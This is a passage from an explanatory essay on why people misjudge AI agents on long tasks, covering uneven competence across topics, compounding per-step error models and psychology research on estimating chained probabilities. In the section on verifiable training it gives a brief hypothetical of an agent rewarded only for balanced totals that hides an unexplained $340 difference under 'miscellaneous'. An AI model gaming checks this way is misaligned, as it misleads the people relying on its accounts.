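Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests, to find out what workers believed about separate topics. It treats a score as a noisy function of a − d, where a is ability and d is the difficulty of the question set. The researchers applied it to the scores workers expected, first with a single ability and then with a separate ability for each of the four topics. Four abilities fit better, so workers did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the four to be much more closely correlated in an AI than in a person, even after seeing results to the contrary. Workers with an inaccurate AI partner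 lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, even though they had already been underestimating it at math and video games.

The AI partner was several language models. For each topic, the researchers picked one whose accuracy matched that of the human partners. This made the comparison fair, since both kinds of partner had nearly the same accuracy on each topic, but it also means the experiment can't show how closely a single AI model's abilities are correlated across topics.

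In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked 240 people's beliefs about a single AI assistant's accuracy across three tasks of ten questions each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

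Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy did carry over between tasks. If a participant's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, required. Someone who moved from the assistant's best task to its worst would therefore tend to start with too high an estimate and lower it too slowly. Participants handed over more questions when they thought the assistant was accurate and fewer when they felt confident in themselves.

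The researchers tested carry-over and delegation separately, but combining their estimates shows roughly how large the effect is. If one person finishes a task believing that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and another believes it is right 40% of the time, the first will start the next task about 12 points more optimistic than the second. If the second has a 50% chance of delegating a question, the first has about a 55% chance. The difference is modest, but it could matter more where nobody reveals the correct answer after each question.

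Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over between unrelated tasks irrational, because they think a rational user would start each one afresh. This seems too strict, since participants couldn't know that the experimenters had fixed each task's accuracy separately, and it is normally sensible to expect some connection between a system's performance on one task and its performance on another. Users go wrong when they assume this connection is closer than it is.

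Ten or twelve answers in a row are probably enough to give people a general impression of a system, while a single answer about a television comedy tells them little about how well it does arithmetic. This would explain why the two experiments may seem to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most pairs of questions changed nobody's mind.

### The jagged frontier

The best-known evidence of uneven competence in professional work comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues first reported in 2023. They gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked alone, some could use GPT-4 as a chatbot, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product innovation assignment, consultants who used GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work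 that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Of those without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. Although they were experts in this kind of work, they couldn't tell which assignment GPT-4 would get wrong.

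The researchers called the boundary between what AI can and cannot do well a "jagged technological frontier". The experiment used only one type of assignment on each side of that boundary, so it shows that AI can be uneven within a single profession but not how often it is. It also tested GPT-4, an older model, and a current one might well find the clue.

Newer models still differ from people in ways people would not expect. *CogGym* (2026) compares human answers in psychology experiments with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to belong with them. Only two of 11 said yes, while all three models said yes in all ten runs because all the numbers were odd. The models' answer is defensible, so this is a difference in judgement rather than a failure, but it would surprise someone who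 used their own reaction to predict the models'. The researchers deliberately picked out extreme cases like this one.

### Why competence is uneven

The most common explanation for uneven competence is that developers can train a model much more effectively on tasks whose success a computer can check. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this property verifiability and considers it the best predictor of what AI will do well. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. This requires the developer to be able to restart the task, run many attempts efficiently and score each one automatically.

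Programming meets all three conditions, because tests either pass or fail. So does much of mathematics. Carlini's C compiler, from the previous section, was close to an ideal case, with standard test suites to pass and an existing compiler to compare against. Deciding how to position a brand meets none of the conditions very well. A model can still be good at such work, but it has to get there by imitating human examples or by carrying over what it learned elsewhere. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, gives the example of models that are superb at code but can give foolish advice on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. (The car has to be there.)

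This explains broad differences between fields better than it explains particular gaps. The number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry" is easy to check, yet Dreyfuss and Raux note that ChatGPT got it wrong during the same period that it passed an MBA course in operations management. The usual explanation is that language models process text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time. A task can also be easy to check even though no developer has trained a model on it.

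An automatic check can also reward the wrong behavior. A program can easily test whether the totals in a set of accounts agree. If training rewarded an agent only for that, the agent would get full reward for posting an unexplained $340 difference to "miscellaneous".

### From chatbots to agents

None of the experiments described here tested an agent that works through a task with tools. Vafa and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues, and *CogGym* all tested models that answer questions, although Kelly and colleagues call theirs an "AI agent". The consultants used a chatbot, and the assistant in the 2026 experiment gave answers the researchers had written in advance. People may well generalize about agents in the same way, since the habit comes from judging other people, but none of these studies tested this.

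Some evidence suggests that agents themselves are uneven in competence. Engineers at Answer.AI gave Devin 20 jobs and could find no pattern that predicted which ones would succeed. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by Merali in which better models raised people's productivity less in multi-step work with agents than in analytical tasks without agents.

A long task usually contains several kinds of work, so uneven competence is harder to avoid. In the month-end reconciliation, a developer can use automatic checks to train an agent to match payments to invoices. It is harder to train an agent this way to suspect that two supplier names belong to one firm, and harder still to train it to realize that it should ask somebody in sales about a dinner. The hotel claim needed only the first kind of skill, so the agent could file it perfectly without giving the employee any evidence about the others.

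## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent could have every skill the month-end reconciliation requires and still fail, because it has to use those skills correctly 60 times in a row. A chance of error too small to notice in a five-step expense claim can determine whether the reconciliation succeeds.

### Multiplying the steps

Let p be the agent's per-step reliability, the probability that it gets a step right when the earlier steps were right. Suppose that p is the same at every step and that a single error ruins the result. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

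p × p × ... × p = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will file a five-step claim correctly in about 90% of runs (0.98^5). At the same accuracy per step, it will complete a 60-step reconciliation correctly in only about 30% of runs (0.98^60).

| Per-step reliability | 5 steps | 20 steps | 60 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 30% | 2% |
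| 99% | 95% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% | 82% |

A job of n steps requires a per-step reliability of p = target^(1/n), where target is the desired chance of completing the whole job. A 90% chance of success over 60 steps requires 99.8% reliability per step, or about one error in 570 steps. The employee could hardly establish that by watching expense claims, because by the rule of three it would take about 1,700 correct steps in a row, or some 340 flawless claims.

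Short tests can also make people too pessimistic about progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that an agent with per-step reliability p succeeds at rate s on tasks of up to about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. An increase from 99% to 99.5% on a short test can therefore mean that the agent can complete tasks twice as long, even though the small gain may look like stalled progress.

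### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents often notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent catches and fixes a share d of its errors, its effective reliability rises from p to

p + (1 − p)d

If an agent catches and fixes 90% of its errors (d = 0.9), its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99.8%, and it completes the 60-step chain 89% of the time. If it catches only half, it completes the chain 55% of the time. Checking can also introduce errors: if the agent catches 90% of its mistakes but wrongly "corrects" 1% of the steps it had right, its success rate on the chain falls from 89% to 49%.

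The formula p^n assumes that the agent catches an error immediately or never. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing it against a model in which an agent that has gone wrong can get back on track at any later step. If the agent goes wrong with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r), however long the task is. With e = 2% and r = 20%, that chance is 91% after both 60 and 6,000 steps. The agent can recover only if the damage is reversible, as when it has matched a payment to the wrong invoice. It can't easily take back money it has sent.

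Errors may also cluster. Suppose half the agent's jobs come from firms whose books it handles with 99.9% accuracy per step, and half from firms where its accuracy is 96.1%. The average is still 98%, but the agent now completes 52% of 60-step jobs, because most of its errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway. Its success rate on five-step jobs hardly changes (91%), so short tasks wouldn't reveal the difference. For a firm with the harder books, the agent would complete 9% of reconciliations.

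Some steps don't matter much. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this point about tokens, the chunks of text that a language model writes one at a time. It assigns a much lower error rate to all but a small number of key tokens. If only 15 of the 60 steps in the reconciliation can ruin the result, and each is 98% reliable, the run succeeds 74% of the time. But if all the errors expected across the 60 steps fall on those 15, each goes wrong 8% of the time and the success rate is back to 29%. Long tasks are safer than p^n suggests only if the number of steps that matter grows more slowly than the total number of steps.

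Finally, one mistake can cause others, as a wrongly matched payment does. The later mistakes make the failure worse and harder to repair, but they don't lower p^n, because a run already counts as failed at its first error. If the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 10% after its first mistake, it will get 3.2 of 60 steps wrong on average, compared with 1.2 if the rate stays at 2%.

### A half-life for agents

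Most real work doesn't come divided into countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured length by the time a skilled person would need, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

where T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes one day's work 50% of the time will complete two connected days' work 25% of the time. It makes no difference whether someone describes an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute ones.

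The horizon for any other success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under nine minutes.

Ord compared this half-life curve with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software. It fit about as well overall as METR's own curve, despite having one adjustable number instead of two, but it fit some models worse than others. The half-life curve predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports ratios between a sixth and a quarter for the models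 it covers. Agents therefore failed at relatively short tasks more often than the half-life curve predicts.

The half-life model fit human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better than AI agents at repairing their mistakes, though Ord noted that the pattern could also arise from pooling people of different ability.

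In February 2026, after someone else reanalyzed the data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim of a constant rate. The new analysis used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the agent with the ten-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of an hour and a half and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer. Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right, since METR had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

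In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that pooled success curves can't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. A falling rate would be good news for anyone who delegates long tasks, because an agent that had got through the first hour would probably finish. But if an agent fails at a constant rate within every task, and that rate is higher on some tasks than on others, the pooled success rate will drop steeply at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then level off because it still completes the easy ones. This looks the same as a falling failure rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

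Repeated runs offer a way to test whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the rate falls, they should both succeed as often as a single run does on tasks more than twice as long, and if it rises, on tasks less than twice as long. For the strongest models in METR's two data releases, Zhao's median estimates correspond to tasks only 1.3 and 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. This inference depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the data, such as that tasks of every length include the same mix of easy and hard ones. In the newer release, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. But Zhao found no evidence of a fall in any of the main analyses. Even a real rise might mean only that,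 as tasks get longer, their difficulty increases faster for agents than for people.

### The same task made longer

To separate length from difficulty, researchers need to lengthen one task while keeping its steps the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task so simple that only length could make it hard. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

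When models had to look up values and add them to a running total, nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models did the lookups and the additions almost perfectly when the researchers tested each separately, but struggled to do both while keeping track of the total. A user who had tested only the separate skills would therefore have overestimated how well the models would do on the full task.

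The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this was because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. They rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then scored turn 100 on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect. The more wrong answers the researchers planted, the worse the models did, and larger models were just as susceptible. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, which for a text full of errors is with another error.

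Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, didn't have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct answers rather than likely text. They may also have benefited from starting their working afresh each turn, since deleting old turns from the conversation helped the other models. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped much less, because the checks used up space and introduced new arithmetic errors.

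Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single response. When Sinha and colleagues named all the words in one message, large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

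All of these models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than what agents usually do. To see whether self-conditioning also affects agents, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures in a test of general assistance, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may have failed for other reasons.

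### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, just over a million. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has effectively no chance of completing it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, to solve the puzzle perfectly.

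They did so by never asking the model for more than one move at a time. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the position it would produce. The system asked the same question several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a contest with a lead of k votes with probability

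1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong and a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the system picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, which gives it a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Longer tasks need a bigger lead, but the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost stays manageable.

Voting fails if the votes tend to be wrong together. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong, so they discarded these answers rather than repairing them. This reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

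The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Every move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match. The current position contained everything the model needed, and moves got no harder as the researchers added disks. The researchers already knew every correct move, so they could also measure the error rate in advance. Voting helped only slightly in the running-total task, perhaps because the model read the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, before each vote.

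In theory, the same voting would raise the success rate of the 60-step reconciliation from 30% to over 99.9%. Matching a payment to an invoice might come close to that, since it is a small decision and the system can compare the answers. But if the agent doesn't realize that two supplier names belong to one firm, it will probably make the same mistake on every vote.

### Success against length in 2026

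*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) measured how success falls with task length in more varied work. It tested 12 models as assistants that see through a wearable camera and talk a person through everyday jobs, such as clearing up a laboratory. The rooms were simulated, and another AI model played the person. Task length was the number of actions the person needed with perfect guidance.

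Success dropped quickly as that number grew, especially when the assistant had to plan or give step-by-step guidance. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest model in the test, succeeded in 85% of tasks that called for a decision, often based on a single scene, but in only 25% of planning tasks and 20% of guidance tasks. The simulated person completed every task when the guidance was perfect, so the tasks were possible. Most failures began when the assistant misread the scene or forgot something, and the mistake carried over into its later instructions.

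These results don't give a per-step error rate, partly because the longer tasks also involved different work. Agents also had more chances to go wrong than the reference solution suggests. In guidance tasks, even successful runs usually took more than twice as many actions as necessary.

The scores suggest that failures clustered in some tasks rather than being spread evenly. In guidance tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 met 32% of the objectives on average. If it had an independent 32% chance of meeting each one, it would complete a task with three objectives about 3% of the time. Yet it fully completed 20% of these tasks. Each category had only 20 tasks, so that 20% represents four tasks.

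### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used p^n to argue that language models are a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each new token from the text so far. LeCun assumed that every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), he added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He was still calling such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

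The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it requires errors to be equally likely at every token, independent of one another and impossible to recover from. If e were 1%, a model's chance of a correct answer would fall to one half after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

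The assumption that errors are permanent is even weaker. In the forum debate *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant objected that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant offered a better version of LeCun's argument. Models learn from human writing, and people writing about chess rarely claim that a player has lost a queen that is still on the board. A model that makes this mistake is soon continuing a kind of text that was rare in its training data, and it may go on as if the mistake were true. The participant argued that developers could prevent this only with a collection of models' mistakes and corrections so large that it would probably never exist.

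Self-conditioning is good evidence for that diagnosis in models that answer directly. But reasoning models overcame it in the same experiment, without anyone having to write out all those corrections. In reinforcement learning, a model can make its own mistakes during training and earn a reward when it still reaches the right result.

Long runs since then don't fit LeCun's formula either. Carlini's C compiler comes to about a million tokens if each of its 100,000 lines takes ten. For an even chance of writing that many without a permanent error, the error rate per token, e, would have to be below one in a million. The agents made errors far more often than that, but tests exposed the errors and the agents could fix them. One such success is enough to refute the claim that errors must always accumulate until the work fails.

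The formula is a better guide when an agent can't discover its mistakes. In the reconciliation, the agent can use a bank statement to find a payment it matched to the wrong invoice. But the agreement about the dinner was never written down, so the agent has almost no chance of catching that error unless it asks.

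## Why people overestimate the chance that a whole chain succeeds

An employee who knew that the agent got 98% of steps right could use a calculator to work out its chance of completing a 60-step reconciliation. Most people would guess instead, and psychologists have found since at least the 1960s that such guesses tend to be too high.

### Seven draws in a row

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. They could win one bet by drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, and another by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9^7, or 48%. Most also preferred the 50% bet to one that required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which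 had a 52% chance of winning.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) explains both choices by anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. Here people start from the chance of success on one draw, and they don't come down far enough from 90% or go up far enough from 10%. The same thing happens with ordinary multiplication. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order, so that the first few products were small, and their median answer was 512.

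Tversky and Kahneman thought this bias was particularly important in planning. A new product succeeds only if a series of things go right, and if there are enough of them, the overall chance can be low even when each is very likely. They concluded that people will be too optimistic about whether a plan will succeed or a project will finish on time. They expected the same bias to make people underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can malfunction if any essential part does. People can make both mistakes about the reconciliation. If the agent has a 30% chance of getting all 60 steps right, it has a 70% chance of making at least one error, which is hard to believe for someone who starts from an error rate of 2% per step.

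Bar-Hillel's experiment is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size, because people who chose the seven draws gave up only two percentage points in their chance of winning. Choices between bets can also reflect people's preferences, not just their beliefs about the odds. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* reports that people value a gamble with several stages differently from a simple gamble with the same odds, and become more averse to it as the chance of winning rises. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, found no inconsistency in how people treated the two types of gamble when each person made only one choice, which the researchers then played out. Asking people to estimate the probability is a better way to measure the size of the error.

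### Knowing the odds of each part

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed participants sets of three spinners like those in children's games, each partly black, and asked them to estimate the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. Participants judged 12 sets, whose true chances were 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%. The chance that all three stop on black can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does, but only 22% of participants kept every estimate within that limit.

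The true chances averaged just under 5%. Participants who broke the limit at most twice estimated 7% on average, while those who broke it at least ten times estimated 34%. Yet both groups judged single spinners about equally well, and fairly accurately, so their mistake was in how they combined the odds. Describing the spinners as a sequence that ended at the first miss, which is the version most like an agent's task, didn't help.

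Even participants who generally respected the limit rated a set of three equally likely spinners about twice as likely to succeed as a set that had the same overall odds but included one spinner with very little black. They may have anchored on the weakest spinner, since it always came first. The difference disappeared when Fischhoff gave the odds as numbers. If people judge agents in a similar way, sixty slightly unreliable steps will look safer than a job with one obviously hard step, even when the two are equally likely to fail.

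Anchoring is probably only part of the explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981) concluded in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies in different situations and that all of them lead to overestimates.

### The conjunction fallacy

This error is easy to confuse with the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

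Those students broke the conjunction rule, which states that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Bar-Hillel had tested the stricter multiplication rule, which gives the exact probability:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Suppose the employee believes that the agent gets each step right 98% of the time and has an 85% chance of completing all 60. If errors are independent and never corrected, the employee has broken the multiplication rule, which gives about 30%. The conjunction fallacy is a different error, in which someone thinks the agent is more likely to complete the whole job than to get one of its steps right. The employee hasn't made that error, because 85% is less than 98%.

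Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged Linda by resemblance, since she sounds much more like a feminist than like a bank teller. A plausible cause can also make a combination of events seem more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year, and the average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, and gave 0.47%. The invasion provided a plausible reason for suspending relations, which made the second scenario seem more likely even though it required an additional event.

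This could matter for agents that write out a plan before they start. "I will match the payments, ask sales about the dinner and then close the month" sounds more convincing than "I will close the month", even though the longer version commits the agent to more. Some of that extra confidence is reasonable, because an agent that mentions the dinner has at least noticed it. But Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios will lean toward expecting a plan with likely steps to succeed, because it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

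### Asking for counts

How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how the question is worded. In another of the 1983 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students who answered, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. When students also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55, the figure fell to 11%.

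The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses such results to argue that many supposed errors come from the way experimenters ask about probability. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, so a student who calls the feminist bank teller more probable may be answering a different question from the one the experimenter meant. Asking "how many out of 100?" is much less ambiguous.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that people also make large errors about frequencies. In the 1983 paper, students expected about 13 seven-letter words ending in "-ing" in four pages of a novel. Other students expected about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" is one of these. Using counts also helped Fischhoff's participants only a little when they estimated how many of the 12 sets of spinners would come up all black. The expected number was about 0.6. Even the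 participants with the most consistent estimates gave a number about three times as high as those estimates implied, though they could answer only in whole numbers.

Gigerenzer's objection is therefore stronger against the Linda problem than against Bar-Hillel's finding. Someone who uses counts still has to carry them through the whole chain. If the agent starts 100 reconciliations and gets each step right 98% of the time, 82 are still free of errors after 10 steps, 67 after 20, 45 after 40, and 30 after 60. This is the same multiplication as before, but with counts the reader can see how a loss of two jobs in the first step grows to a loss of 70 by step 60.

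### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has run late. This is the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56, leaving out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their best estimate, and fewer than half met their estimate for the case where everything went as badly as it could. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have found the bias in many personal, academic and work tasks.

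Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish their work. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% were about past experience and only 3% were about possible problems. Reminding people of earlier projects removed the optimistic bias only when they also had to describe how the new assignment could finish as close to its deadline as their assignments usually did. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate on average, because some people had become too pessimistic.

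The last experiment in the series suggests that people who are too optimistic about their own work need not be too optimistic about an agent's. A new group of students predicted when earlier participants would finish a computer assignment. The participants had expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, but the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were more likely than the participants to think about obstacles and the participants' records.

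An employee who delegates the accounts is in some ways an observer, and might be similarly cautious. But the employee may still think of the month-end close as their own project, and people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Developers, for example, have overestimated how much time it saved them. The planning fallacy is also about when a task will be finished, and an agent can finish on time with the wrong result, so the fallacy is weaker evidence about long agent tasks than the experiments with marbles and spinners.

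A common remedy is to unpack a task, or list its parts, before estimating the whole. A course blog at Colby College, drawing on one study, suggests replacing "homework" with items such as "chemistry notes" and "history article". Unpacking should help people estimate time, because durations add up and people can't allow time for a part they have forgotten. It is less clearly useful for estimating the chance of success, because Fischhoff's participants could see every part and still overestimated the chance of the whole.

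People's estimates also depend on what they list. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1974 that an expedition can seem extremely dangerous if someone vividly describes everything that might go wrong, and much safer than it is if the dangers don't come to mind. Someone who lists the 60 steps in the reconciliation may therefore think the job looks well organized, but would think it looked hopeless after listing 60 possible failures.

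### Multiplying too many doubts

People who know that long chains often fail can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the chance of success. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he later won. (Six 50% chances in a row come to 1.6%.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the article as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages that an event must pass through, gives each too low a probability and multiplies them to get a figure that is far too low.

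One surprising result can't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was objecting after the fact. But the weakness he describes doesn't depend on how the election went. People tend to choose middling probabilities because they worry that higher ones will sound overconfident, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of prediction markets in late March 2016, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. That required about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, and each figure might have sounded rash on its own. The page adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find such arguments especially persuasive.

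The reconciliation's 60 steps make six stages of ten. At 98% per step, the agent completes each stage correctly 82% of the time and the whole job 30% of the time. A cautious manager who finds 82% generous and estimates 60% for every stage will get 5% for the whole job. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out, much smaller adjustments have the same effect if there are enough of them. Lowering the estimate for each of the 60 steps from 98% to 95% also gives 5%. So the employee who guessed 85% and the manager who calculated 5% could have been assessing the same agent on the same job.

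Even accurate figures for each stage can give too low an answer if the manager ignores how the stages are related. In the earlier mix of firms with easy and hard books, the agent completes the first stage 83% of the time. But most jobs that are still correct after five stages come from the easier firms, so its chance of passing the sixth is 95%. Assuming 83% for all six stages gives an overall success rate of 33%, while the agent completes 52% of the jobs. A job may also succeed even if the agent fails a stage. If the agent never asks about the dinner, for example, somebody in sales might still mention it before the accounts close.

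Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) that estimated the odds of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. This is a good reason to distrust stage probabilities that somebody made up, especially if they already knew what answer they wanted. It is a much weaker objection to multiplying success rates from real runs, provided each rate comes from runs that had gone well up to that stage.

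### From marbles to agents

None of these experiments involved an AI agent. The older ones support the claim that people who know the chance of success at each step usually overestimate the chance that every step succeeds. The employee, however, has to infer the chance at each step from a few expense claims, and may not even think of the reconciliation as a chain. In that case, the employee's guess comes from a general impression of the agent, and anchoring on a single step can't explain it.

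The experimental chains were also short. Fischhoff's had three links and Bar-Hillel's had seven, so they can't show how far off people's estimates would be for 60 steps. Researchers could test this by telling people an agent's per-step reliability, asking them to estimate its chance of completing 5, 20 and 60 steps, and comparing those estimates with how often the agent finishes in real runs.

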